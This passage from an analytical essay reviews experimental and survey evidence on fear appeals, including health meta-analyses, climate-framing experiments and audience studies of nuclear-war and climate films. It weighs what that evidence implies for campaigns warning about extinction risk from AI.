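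More experiments of the kind the critics want would help only if the messages changed people's beliefs. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment in which about 370 people read articles that varied in threat and efficacy. The more threatening article did not strengthen readers' intentions to follow precautions. But it raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, presumably because they had already heard a great deal about Covid. The result is therefore little evidence of how an article that truly alarmed them would have affected their intentions. AI campaigners could run into the same problem if extinction warnings become familiar.

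### Which assurance helps

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as having an efficacy statement if it told readers that the remedy works, that they could carry it out, or both. Bigsby and Albarracín separated these two kinds of statement. They left out studies that measured only attitudes, leaving 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. All but 15 of the comparisons came from the earlier pool, so the similar average effect of 0.31 does not independently confirm the earlier result.

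Fear appeals that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that did not mention whether it works. The effect was similar with assurances about the reader's own ability (0.29) and without them (0.31). Bigsby and Albarracín then looked at 19 comparisons in which experimenters had varied the efficacy information within a frightening message. Adding information about the remedy alone raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73, and adding information about both the remedy and the reader's ability raised them by 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

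The finding about the remedy is fairly solid, but the finding about ability is weaker. Only one of the 84 manuscripts in the analysis, a 1987 study of exercise, varied information about ability independently of information about the remedy. After adjustment for topic and the other assurances, the estimated benefit of an assurance about ability ranged from −0.29 to 0.50, so the benefit could still be substantial.

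Telling people that they can do something may also fail to convince them. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues of attempts to raise people's sense of risk, not all of which were fear appeals. Those attempts had a much larger advantage when they actually raised both the belief that the remedy works and people's confidence in their own ability (0.98) than when they raised only the belief that the remedy works (0.38). That confidence may therefore matter a good deal, even if a sentence of encouragement does little to create it.

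These results are encouraging for messages that seek only stated support for a law, which depends mainly on the belief that the law would work. If a campaigner can add one sentence to a leaflet on licensing virus laboratories, "Inspectors could close an unsafe laboratory before a virus escaped" is probably a better choice than "You can make your voice heard." The choice is harder if the aim is to get people to write to their representatives. Assuring people that they can get a tetanus vaccine removes little doubt, because almost anyone can get one. Assuring them that they can take political action could help more, if the campaigner can make it believable.

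If saying that a remedy works makes a warning more persuasive, campaigners have a reason to exaggerate how well a treaty or licensing law would work, even when they describe the danger accurately. The experiments measured whether such assurances persuade people, not whether they are true. Many of the health remedies had good evidence behind them, but a new law to prevent extinction would usually have less.

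### From health advice to public policy

The subject of a warning may matter less than expected. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' pool, the average effect was 0.28 for health messages and 0.31 for the 43 samples on other subjects. However, many of the other messages also recommended personal precautions, such as driving more slowly or using a child's car seat. People who take these precautions get much of the benefit themselves. A voter who supports a treaty gets almost no benefit unless governments adopt it, and may have to accept higher prices or slower technical progress in return.

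The 13 samples about the environment or society are closer to policy, and their average effect was 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín, who counted only intentions and behaviour, found an average of 0.06 for 11 environmental comparisons. Their published interval, 0.02 to 0.11, looks too narrow for 2,228 people, since sampling error alone would give about −0.02 to 0.14, which includes zero. The two analyses used different studies and adjustments, so the gap between 0.24 and 0.06 may not be due only to the difference between attitudes and action. Policy support is a kind of attitude, so 0.24 is probably the better guide to how a warning could affect a poll, while 0.06 is a better guide to how many people would change what they do.

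The participants were also unusually young, with an average age of about 23, and 145 of the samples consisted of university students. The average effect was 0.34 for students but only 0.14 for the 45 samples from the general population. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count this as a real difference, because the two intervals overlapped. Comparing the two figures directly gives a gap of 0.20, with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.37. This suggests that the difference may be real, though comparing enough groups will produce a gap like this by chance. A campaigner addressing a whole country should plan for an effect closer to 0.14 than to 0.29.

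Timing is also a problem, because people in about 80% of the samples answered questions on the day they saw the message, usually after seeing it once. Only 27 samples were questioned more than two weeks later. The later measurements do not show the effect fading, but they come from different studies from the same-day ones, and few people in any of these studies faced an organised opposition. Between a warning and a vote on a treaty, voters may hear for months that the danger is invented or that the treaty would help a rival country.

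The broad advice to explain the remedy and not rely on ever more frightening descriptions is therefore more likely to apply to policy than any particular effect size. Both parts of the advice concern how people weigh a danger against a response, which they must also do when the response is a law.

The experiments offer much less guidance on who should deliver the warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that a fear appeal from a respected public institution would work better than one from a company with something to gain, but too few of the studies described the source for them to test this. Most health warnings come from people with no obvious stake in the reader's decision. When an AI company warns about its own technology and recommends a law that would bind its competitors too, readers also have to judge the company's motives.

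## Survey experiments on climate warnings

Climate researchers often ask participants about taxes, energy targets and candidates, so their results are more direct evidence than the health experiments of whether a warning increases support for a policy. They have tested changes as small as a single word and texts about catastrophe that take several minutes to read.

These experiments are a limited guide to extinction warnings because the climate texts describe floods, heat and hunger rather than the end of humanity, and most participants already accept the danger. In the 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, average belief in climate change was 85.7 out of 100 before any treatment. Fewer people would already be convinced of a less familiar danger, so a warning about it could change more minds but would also meet more disbelief.

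### Changing one word

In 2019 the Guardian newspaper began to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". USC Price School's *Just say “climate change” – not “climate emergency”* quotes the editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, who thought the old phrase too passive and gentle for a catastrophe. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene*, a review of climate language, notes that "emergency" adds a sense of immediacy and danger and fits the way governments already plan for disasters. These arguments concern what the word means, but several experiments have tested whether it changes readers' minds.

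In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed participants made-up tweets that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The New Statesman (2021) reports a sample of 2,333. According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle*, the tweets appeared under the Associated Press's name and contained a headline, a picture and the opening of a story. Some stories covered harm, such as wildfires, some covered responses, such as states' climate plans, and some covered both.

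The choice of term had no detectable effect on fear, hope, policy support, intended political action or the belief that people could solve the problem together, but "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. If the three terms went to equal groups, each had about 778 readers, and the margin of error for comparing two terms is about 0.1 in d. Feldman and Hart could easily have missed an effect of 0.05, but they would probably have detected one of 0.2.

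The subject of the story mattered more. Readers of stories about harm felt more fear, less hope and less belief that collective action could work than readers of stories about responses. In an interview with Grist, Feldman said that readers find stories about solutions more credible and resist them less.

*Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) reports a larger test that randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". "Climate change" and "global warming" caused the most concern and "climate justice" the least. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" fell in between, and neither made the problem seem more urgent than the two familiar terms did. Support for climate-friendly policies varied less but was also lowest for "climate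 justice".

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues think unfamiliarity explains much of this pattern. Nearly 90% of respondents knew "climate change" and "global warming", but only 33% knew "climate justice". People who did not recognise their term were less likely to express concern or support policies. This is only a correlation, because respondents were randomly assigned a term regardless of whether they knew it. People who follow climate news may both recognise more terms and worry more.

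Unfamiliarity seems to explain the poor showing of "climate justice" better than its possible left-wing associations do. Among Democrats, 71% were concerned about "climate justice" and 91% about "climate change", a gap of 20 points. Among Republicans, the figures were 23% and 37%, a gap of 14 points. If the phrase had done poorly mainly because it sounded left-wing, the gap should have been larger among Republicans. Some political dislike may still have contributed.

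Feldman explained her own result in almost the opposite way, suggesting to Grist that "crisis" and "emergency" had become so common that readers no longer noticed them. By one count, "climate emergency" was 76 times more common in 2021 than in 2018. A term can spread that fast from a tiny base and still be less familiar than "climate change", so both explanations may hold for different readers. As people get used to "emergency", it should work better if unfamiliarity is the problem and worse if overuse is.

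A third set of experiments found that the choice of term had no effect in either direction. Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, tested ten terms, including "global heating" and "carbon pollution", first in 63 countries and then in the United States. About 74% of participants in the first study and 57% in the second were willing to take action, whichever term they read. Young (2025), in *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action*, reports that the American study included "global boiling" and also found no effect on concern or policy support.

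Older studies found that wording mattered, but inconsistently. In 2011, Schuldt and colleagues reported that Republicans were 16 percentage points more likely to say the phenomenon was real when the question called it "climate change" instead of "global warming", while other Americans answered both versions alike. In 2013, students who read about a "climate crisis" were the least concerned of any group. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling on reactions of the Taiwanese public* also tested labels, and Grist reports that "crisis" backfired among conservatives there. Feldman and Hart looked for a similar effect of ideology and did not find one.

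The larger and more recent experiments are the better guide to current practice. In *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change, Just Call It Climate Change* (The Conversation, 2024), Bruine de Bruin and Sinatra advise writers to use familiar terms. Campaigners who want to persuade have little reason to choose "emergency", though they may still prefer the word because they think it is accurate. The findings on terminology do not extend to extinction-threat framing, which does more than rename the problem.

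### Threats against opportunities

A campaigner also has to choose which reasons to give for a policy. Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support for climate policies*, compared many reasons at once by running a conjoint experiment with about 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, the UK and the US. In a conjoint experiment, researchers assemble messages from interchangeable parts and let chance pick each part. Here the parts were:

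- climate change as the greatest threat, or tackling it as the greatest opportunity
- effects on the economy, the environment, health or migration
- effects on the reader personally, the community, the country or the world
- effects now, by 2030 or by 2050.

These parts make 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 96 different messages. Each participant saw five pairs of messages and picked the one in each pair that would make them more likely to support climate policies.

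Each part of a message is chosen at random, so a health message is no more likely than a migration message to be about the whole world or about 2050. The researchers can therefore calculate the share of health messages that people chose, whatever else those messages contained. This share, which they call the marginal mean, is 50% for a part that makes no difference, so they can attribute any difference from 50% to health.

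The marginal mean understates how often one part beats another. Suppose opportunity messages win 56% of their contests with threat messages. Half the time, an opportunity message faces another opportunity message, and those contests must average 50%, so the marginal mean for opportunity would be only 53%.

In China, the UK and the US, people chose opportunity messages more often than threat messages. In India there was no clear difference, and in Germany people chose threat messages more often. Dasandi and colleagues suggest that German politicians and media have stressed the threat for so long that an opportunity message seems to play it down. This explanation is plausible, but the team thought of it after seeing the result, and a result from one country cannot confirm it.

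The advantage of opportunity messages was larger among people who were not concerned about climate change, mainly because of the British and American respondents. Campaigners most need to win over these people and might be most tempted to frighten them. Unconcerned people made up a quarter of the American sample and less than 17% of the other samples.

People also tended to prefer messages about the world to messages about themselves. This seems to conflict with the health experiments, in which fear appeals worked better when they stressed the reader's own risk. Dasandi and colleagues think readers may not have experienced the harms in the messages but could easily believe that others had. The recommended action may also matter, because people deciding whether to wear sunscreen need to know their own risk, while people judging a national policy may care more about what it does for everyone.

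The design has a serious weakness as a measure of policy support because it asked participants which message would persuade them more, and people are not always good judges of that. Participants also had to choose one message even if neither would have persuaded them or they opposed climate policy altogether. Dasandi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the people who would pay nothing for climate policies and found similar results. This makes it less likely that opponents distorted the comparison, but it does not show that anyone's support rose.

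The threat and opportunity messages differed in content as well as tone. A message about the opportunities of tackling climate change implies that tackling it would work, which a message about the threat may not do. Some of the opportunity messages' advantage may therefore come from response efficacy, which also strengthened fear appeals about health.

### The same policies for different reasons

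In *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden about their support for three European Union proposals: nearly doubling the share of renewable energy, improving energy efficiency, and setting a minimum tax on energy for heating and transport.

Half the participants first read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy shortages and the need to secure future supplies. The other half read about floods, droughts, food shortages and the need to avoid further climate change. The proposals were the same for both groups. Lindahl and colleagues expected the energy-security introduction to win more support, because American and Finnish experiments had suggested it would.

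The choice of text made almost no difference to support, which averaged 4.79 out of 7 after the energy-security text and 4.76 after the climate text. With a standard deviation of about 1.45, this is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.02.

The researchers asked people which recent crisis had most changed how they saw their future and grouped them by their answers. The average concealed differences between these groups. The table shows how the climate text changed support compared with the energy-security text.

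| Crisis ranked first | Share of sample | Change in support (7-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate | 24% | +0.24 |
| Energy and the war in Ukraine | 17% | +0.09 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Covid-19 | 17% | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 20% | −0.17 |
| Economy | 21% | −0.32 |

Weighted by each group's share, the changes add up to about −0.03, which matches the overall difference. The climate text gained support from one part of the public and lost about as much from another. The reason given for the policy therefore affected who supported it, which the average alone does not show. This could matter in a legislature where a law needs votes from several parties.

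Lindahl and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people respond well to reasons that match their own priorities. This does not fit the people who ranked the energy crisis first, who should have preferred the energy-security text but if anything leaned towards the climate one. Alternatively, the climate text may have put off people who were already suspicious of climate policy, whatever else they cared about.

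The groups may also not be strictly comparable. About 22.4% of people who read the energy text put the economy first, compared with 20.2% of those who read the climate text, and the shares who put energy first differed by a similar amount. Gaps of this size would rarely arise by chance in a sample this large. The introductions may have influenced how people ranked the crises, which would make the figures in the table less reliable.

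Both introductions described a crisis, and nobody rated the proposals without first reading about one. The experiment therefore compares two threats, and cannot show whether either raised support above what the proposals would have received on their own.

### Describing catastrophe

Texts that describe disaster in detail come closer to an extinction warning. In 2011, Feinberg and Willer tested the just-world account in two small experiments. Among people who strongly believed that the world is fair, dire messages increased scepticism about global warming, but a message that ended with possible solutions did not.

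Vlasceanu and colleagues ran a much larger test of a dire message but did not measure belief in a just world. Participants in the negative-emotion exercise read that if they feared only melting glaciers, rising seas and starving polar bears, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". They rated how scared, helpless or guilty they felt before and after reading.

The text did not raise policy support on average, and it appeared to lower support among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe this as a backfire among sceptics, whom they define as people whose belief was below 35 out of 100. But the fall extended up to about 65, so it included people who were undecided. The average hardly moved because few participants had beliefs that low. The researchers asked about belief only after the exercise, so they had to estimate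 what people had believed before it.

The just-world account of this fall in support predicts that the same people would also become less convinced that climate change was real, but the team's estimates show no clear effect of the exercise on belief at any starting level. Some people seem to have turned against the policies without changing their minds about the danger. Reactance might explain this better, as might a feeling that carbon taxes are useless against threats this large. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and it could still have missed a loss of belief confined to people with strong faith in a just world.

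By contrast, willingness to share climate information rose by 12.1 percentage points, and it also rose among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. Since about 57% of all participants were willing to share, the 12.1-point rise is equivalent to a d of a little under 0.3, close to the average for fear appeals about health.

Frightened participants were more willing to share a post about a simple remedy. The post said that giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three could cut food emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. It did not contain the frightening text, so the result does not show that frightening news spreads. This greater willingness to share is roughly what Witte's theory predicts for people who think they can do something about a threat. The same people might have been less willing to share an argument for a carbon tax.

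People completed an average of 5.2 of the eight pages in the tree-planting task, but those who had done the negative-emotion exercise completed fewer than the control group. Lack of time explains part of the pattern across treatments, but perhaps not all of it. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five treatments increased tree planting, while some still reduced it. The team also considered whether people who had already supported a policy or shared a post felt that they had done enough. This seems unlikely, because people who did more of these things also planted more trees. People may also have felt that planting a few trees was pointless after reading about such a large disaster.

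At least one alarming treatment did increase policy support. It described recent disasters in the participant's own region, such as Hurricane Harvey for Americans, and asked people to write about how climate change would affect their family and community. It raised belief by 2.3 points, more than any other treatment, and raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief. This result fits the health evidence on susceptibility better than Dasandi's finding about personal messages does. It also suggests that describing harm does not by itself explain the negative-emotion text's poor result. But the local exercise involved writing as well as reading, so comparing the two treatments does not cleanly test the effect of nearby against distant danger.

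### Support, letters and money

People can say they support a policy without acting on it, so researchers have also looked at what people do when a warning is followed by a chance to act. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, tested 17 short treatments on 31,324 US residents. A megastudy is a large experiment that compares many treatments with the same control group. The control group in this study watched a video about tying knots.

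Even in the control group, intentions to act were much more common than action. About 68% of participants said they would support climate-friendly candidates, and 65% said they would attend a climate march. Only 41% wrote to their representative, although the researchers offered to deliver the letter, and 19% said they had signed a petition. Campaigners who relied on stated intentions would therefore expect too much help.

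Feinberg and Willer, with Kylie Fuller, designed one of the treatments as a remedy for the backfire they had reported in 2011. It asked people why the world should be fair, then described rising seas, stronger hurricanes and failing food supplies. It said that children and the poor would suffer most, but that collective action and innovation could prevent this injustice. The best overall treatment was more cheerful. It described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and help them make friends.

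The table compares these two treatments with one that called climate change the biggest global health threat of the century. The figures are percentage-point changes from the control group, adjusted for how long each treatment took, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Threat, injustice and efficacy | Efficacy and emotional benefits | Global health threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public advocacy, such as sharing a video or joining a march | +4 (1 to 7) | +8 (5 to 11) | +4 (1 to 7) |
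| Political advocacy, such as signing a petition or writing a letter | +1 (−1 to 3) | +4 (2 to 6) | 0 (−2 to 2) |
| Financial advocacy, such as donating | +5 (3 to 8) | +6 (4 to 9) | +4 (2 to 7) |
| Eating less beef and flying less | +1 (−3 to 4) | +6 (3 to 9) | +6 (3 to 9) |

The health-threat treatment, which resembles the fear appeals in the health literature, made people more willing to change their own habits but did not change their political advocacy. Judged only by its effect on personal habits, it would have been one of the best treatments in the study.

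The treatment by Feinberg, Willer and Fuller did not backfire overall, and it raised financial advocacy almost as much as the cheerful treatment did. Its effect on political advocacy was small at best. It may have helped with one political task, writing a letter in favour of climate action. About 37% of people who received it wrote a letter, compared with about 38% of those who received the cheerful treatment and 34% of the control group. With 17 treatments to compare, the three-point difference from the control group could easily be due to chance.

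The experiment can't show whether the threat helped or hindered, because no group received the same frightening description without the remedy. In follow-up studies, Goldwert's team separated the two parts of the cheerful treatment, efficacy and positive emotion, and found that they worked better together than alone. A similar study of threat and efficacy would be more useful to campaigners who want to know whether a warning adds anything to a message about solutions.

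Warnings about threats to something people cherish may work differently from general warnings. The treatment that produced the most letters described climate change as a threat to the American way of life and called protecting the environment patriotic. Another treatment, which presented pollution as a stain on the country's sacred landscapes, raised donations the most. It also increased financial advocacy among Republicans, whom most treatments hardly affected. Both messages describe a loss, but they also give people a reason to be proud of acting.

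In the 63-country experiment, writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised stated policy support more than any other exercise. Here, only about 30% of the people who did this exercise went on to write to their representative in favour of climate action. That share was lower than in the control group and among the lowest of all the treatments, though participants may have been tired of writing letters.

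Dropout rates differed across groups, which makes all these comparisons less certain. About 74% of the threat and injustice group finished the questions about advocacy, compared with 61% of the control group. If the people who left cared less about the climate, the remaining groups were no longer alike. Under the most cautious correction, only the cheerful treatment, the one about sacred landscapes and one about household costs still had clear effects.

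### One warning and years of coverage

The next table sets the main treatments against the outcomes that matter most to a campaign.

| Treatment | Policy support or political advocacy | Sharing and public advocacy | Effort or money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Crisis" or "emergency" instead of "climate change" | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Threat instead of opportunity | Judged less persuasive in three countries of five, more persuasive in Germany | Not measured | Not measured |
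| Climate reasons instead of energy security | No average change; gains and losses between groups | Not measured | Not measured |
| Frightening text without a remedy | No average gain; a fall among people with low or moderate belief | Willingness to share up 12 points | Fewer trees planted |
| Frightening text with a remedy | Political advocacy up 1 point, possibly zero | Up 4 points | Financial advocacy up 5 points |
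| Successful campaigns and the pleasure of taking part | Political advocacy up 4 points | Up 8 points | Financial advocacy up 6 points |

Nearly all these effects come from a single exposure of a few minutes, and it is unclear how long they last. In the megastudy, Goldwert and her colleagues invited participants back after two weeks and found no remaining differences, but only about a quarter returned, leaving roughly 450 people per group. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the largest initial effect (d = 0.30) if it had survived in full, but it could easily have missed an effect half as large.

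A short experiment can also miss effects that build up. Suppose that each alarming news story raised support for a carbon tax by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. None of these experiments could detect so small a change. A hundred stories would raise support by ten points if the effects added up, but would produce no lasting change if each effect faded before the next story arrived. Axios reports that Feldman and Hart thought years of exposure to "crisis" and "emergency" might build support for action, or might cause some audiences to disengage.

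People in the control groups, who read a passage of Dickens or watched a video about knots, had already heard warnings about climate change for years, so the experiments measure the effect of one more message. The first warnings about a danger may have a much larger effect because they tell people something new, but experiments on climate change can no longer test this.

Prolonged coverage can also change policy in ways that random assignment within a country cannot detect. If years of warnings lead a political party to adopt a carbon tax, partisan loyalty may make the party's supporters favour the tax and its opponents turn against it. Both changes would affect the treatment and control groups equally, so the difference between the groups would still be zero.

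## Audience studies of nuclear-war and climate films

In the climate experiments, researchers decided who read each text, whereas people choose whether to watch a film. Films also reach far larger audiences and hold their attention for longer. The most closely studied example is *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. According to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), about 100 million people watched it. It was on in 46% of American homes with a television, and in 62% of the homes that had one switched on at the time.

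The film follows farmers, doctors and airmen around Kansas City before and after the missiles land. Most of the main characters die or are dying by the end, and none of them expresses a view on nuclear weapons policy. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals, expected the film to win them support. They organised viewing parties and discussion guides, and one activist said ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Many conservatives feared it would. In a televised discussion straight after the film, Henry Kissinger complained that it would encourage the country to "make policies by scaring ourselves to death".

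### What the broadcast changed

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. By the second survey, people were thinking about nuclear war more. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Under Witte's model, we would expect the opposite from people whose sense of efficacy had just fallen, although respondents were reporting only their intentions.

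Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched, probably because weeks of news coverage had reached them too. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would therefore underestimate the effect of the whole event.

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the broadcast and concluded that its clearest effect was to make people think more about nuclear war. In one of the studies, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that this effect was strongest among less-educated viewers, who were also especially likely to become more worried. People became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and the chances of rebuilding the country. The extra attention faded after several weeks, and the emotional effects lasted for at least a couple of weeks.

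Policy views did not change after *The Day After*. Fiske cites 14 reports on this point, including Feldman and Sigelman's study. Researchers questioned national, local and classroom samples from minutes to months after the film. The national telephone survey in *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) had the tightest timing, with 510 interviews before the broadcast and 418 after it on the same night. Support for a mutual freeze and opposition to unilateral disarmament stayed the same. Other news had almost no time to affect the answers, but the survey could not capture any effect that takes days to develop.

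Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy or on how likely they thought a nuclear war was, but Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in both.

Few people acted, though some called an antinuclear telephone number or contacted campaign groups, mostly for information. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers.

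### Why support for a freeze stayed flat

Part of the explanation is that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase. By the formula that Tannenbaum and colleagues use, an average fear appeal (d = 0.29) would still have raised support to about 85%. Adams would probably have detected that increase, since the margin of error for the comparison was between five and six points. The smaller effect of fear appeals on the general population (0.14) would have raised support only to about 81%, which could easily have gone undetected in a survey of this size.

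The film also made only half of a fear appeal, because it presented a threat but recommended no policy. ABC refused to show an antinuclear group's advertisement during the broadcast or for 48 hours afterwards. Each side was therefore free to propose its own remedy. As soon as the film ended, Secretary of State George Shultz told ABC's viewers that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that the United States kept nuclear weapons to make sure nobody used them.

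Shultz's argument, or one like it, may have worked. Before the broadcast, 47% of Adams's respondents declined to say whether Ronald Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterwards, 58% declined. If no responses are missing, the 95% interval for this 11-point shift runs from about 5 to 17 points. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. That name seems too strong, because people who stop blaming a president for a danger do not necessarily approve of him more.

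Fiske's more general explanation is that thinking about an issue tends to strengthen the views people already hold. Overpeck describes two families that a television news programme interviewed after the film. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called the film a slap in the face to complacent people, while the Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda. The families agreed on the film's intended message, and neither changed its mind.

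### Nuclear winter and the other news of 1983

Viewers of *The Day After* were also hearing a more literal extinction warning. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues had calculated that even a small nuclear war could darken and cool the planet, an effect known as nuclear winter, and that this might wipe out humanity. According to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis, they bypassed the usual scientific review to reach as many Americans as possible, taking the findings to newspapers, journals and eventually Congress while arguing for smaller arsenals. *Science* published their paper on 23 December, a month after the film. Sagan also sat on ABC's panel on the night of the broadcast, where he compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, worrying about who had more matches.

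The effect of nuclear winter warnings on public opinion is hard to isolate. Support for a freeze had already reached as high as eight in ten in 1982 polls, before the film or Sagan's campaign, so neither can have created it. About as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze, which suggests people will endorse a treaty in a poll without much confidence that it would work. The studies that surveyed people weeks or months after the film measured the combined effect of the film, the nuclear winter publicity and everything else in the news, and they found no change in policy views.

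That other news could have pushed opinion in either direction. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board, and the United States was preparing to station new missiles in West Germany. If the attack on the airliner made Americans less willing to deal with Moscow while the film and the scientists' warnings made them more willing, the polls would also have stayed flat. The survey on the night of the broadcast largely rules this out for the film's immediate effect, but no study rules it out for the warnings about nuclear winter.

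Opinion surveys would also miss an effect on President Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that the film "left me greatly depressed" and that he resolved to make sure there was never a nuclear war. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, describes a book by the communication scholar David Craig whose subtitle credits the film with helping to end the Cold War. Overpeck, however, finds no immediate change in Reagan's foreign policy, since Reagan sped up research on missile defence, which he already favoured, and went ahead with the missiles in Europe.

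### Who buys a ticket

Nearly half of American homes tuned in to *The Day After*. Cinema films reach fewer people, and their audiences may be less representative of the public. *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 Hollywood film, shows global warming shutting down an Atlantic current and setting off a new ice age. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before the film opened and again four weeks later, and conducted extra interviews with people who had seen it.

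In a later essay about his study of *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of people who saw the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who did not. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy, even after he adjusted for demographic and political differences. He concludes that a film can have an impact "at scale". But even among people of the same age, education and party, those who already cared more about the climate may have been more likely to see the film. The audience was about 10% of the population, so even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point.

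A British study shows how large the problem of self-selection can be. *The Age of Stupid*, released in 2009, features an old man in the ruined world of 2055 who asks why people did not save themselves when they could. For *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) gave questionnaires to 241 people before and after they watched the film at an Edinburgh cinema. The share who were "very concerned" about climate change was 81.7% before the film and 83.3% after it. In an earlier survey of the Scottish public, 57% agreed that climate change was an immediate and urgent problem.

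Suppose Howell had questioned people only as they left the cinema and had compared them with the public:

- apparent effect of the film: 83.3 − 57 = 26.3 points
- difference that existed before the film: 81.7 − 57 = 24.7 points
- change during the film: 83.3 − 81.7 = 1.6 points.

About 94% of the apparent effect would have come from who chose to see the film. The two surveys asked different questions, so the exact share means little, but the film plainly attracted people who were already worried. In the previous year, 62% of them had given money to a group that campaigned at least partly on climate change.

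Howell's own before-and-after comparison avoids this mistake, but it could not record any increase among people who had already chosen "very concerned" before the film. When Howell asked viewers directly, 52% said that their concern had increased a lot and 30% said it had increased a bit. Sympathetic viewers may have wanted to give the film credit, so the true effect probably lies between these answers and the 1.6 points.

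Self-selection was probably weaker for *The Day After Tomorrow*, at least in Britain. Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed British filmgoers and found that they were more concerned about climate change after seeing the film. Howell notes that only 5% of that sample went because they were interested in climate change or environmental films. A blockbuster can therefore reach people a campaigning documentary does not. It may also make them more sceptical, since three of the five studies of the film that Howell discusses found that viewers came to think climate change less likely.

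### Ten weeks later

Howell sent a third questionnaire 10 to 14 weeks after the screenings, and 162 of the 241 viewers completed it. The table shows the percentages who were very concerned and who agreed with each of four statements.

| Response | Before | Straight after | 10–14 weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very concerned about climate change | 81.7 | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| Motivated to try to do something about it | 90.2 | 95.8 | 91.4 |
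| Can do something to stop it getting worse | 85.7 | 93.6 | 87.8 |
| Fear that humanity will not do enough | 84.7 | 88.1 | 85.1 |
| Worth lobbying politicians about it | 89.0 | 90.7 | 82.8 |

The film raised motivation and the sense of being able to help, but both had returned to roughly their starting levels by the third questionnaire. Belief in lobbying fell below where it began. Howell suspects the cause was not the film but a scandal over British MPs' expenses, which broke in the meantime. She could not check this because she had no comparison group of people who had not seen the film.

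Some changes in behaviour may have outlasted the change in mood. In the follow-up, 60% of respondents said they were doing at least one thing because of the film, such as driving less. Only 12% (20 people) had contacted a politician because of it. These figures rely on respondents' own explanations of their behaviour, and those who were already doing a lot for the climate had less left to change.

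Viewers who thought the devastation shown in the film was likely also reported taking more action because of the film. About 71% of viewers put the chance of such devastation by 2055 at two in three or higher, although Howell points out that climate scientists did not consider it likely so soon. She asked this question only after the film, so it is unclear how many viewers already believed this. If the film created the belief, it motivated people partly by exaggerating the danger.

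Albert (2023), an organisation that promotes sustainability in film and television, found a similar pattern in a review of research on climate content. Such content raises concern fairly easily, but any change in behaviour is usually short-term. Repeated exposure and a clear call to action help.

### Measuring purchases instead of opinions

Researchers can get around the weaknesses of questionnaires by looking at what people buy. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore effect*, studied sales of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments for projects meant to cancel out the buyer's emissions. In the two months after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, sales rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a showing, relative to areas further away. At other times, sales in both areas followed similar patterns.

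This comparison handles self-selection better than the viewer surveys do. If people near these cinemas had always been greener, they would have bought more offsets before the film too, and Jacobsen would not have mistaken that for an effect of the film. National news about Gore would have affected both kinds of area. But cinemas may have shown the film where interest in the climate was already about to grow, and local publicity may have led some people who never saw the film to buy offsets.

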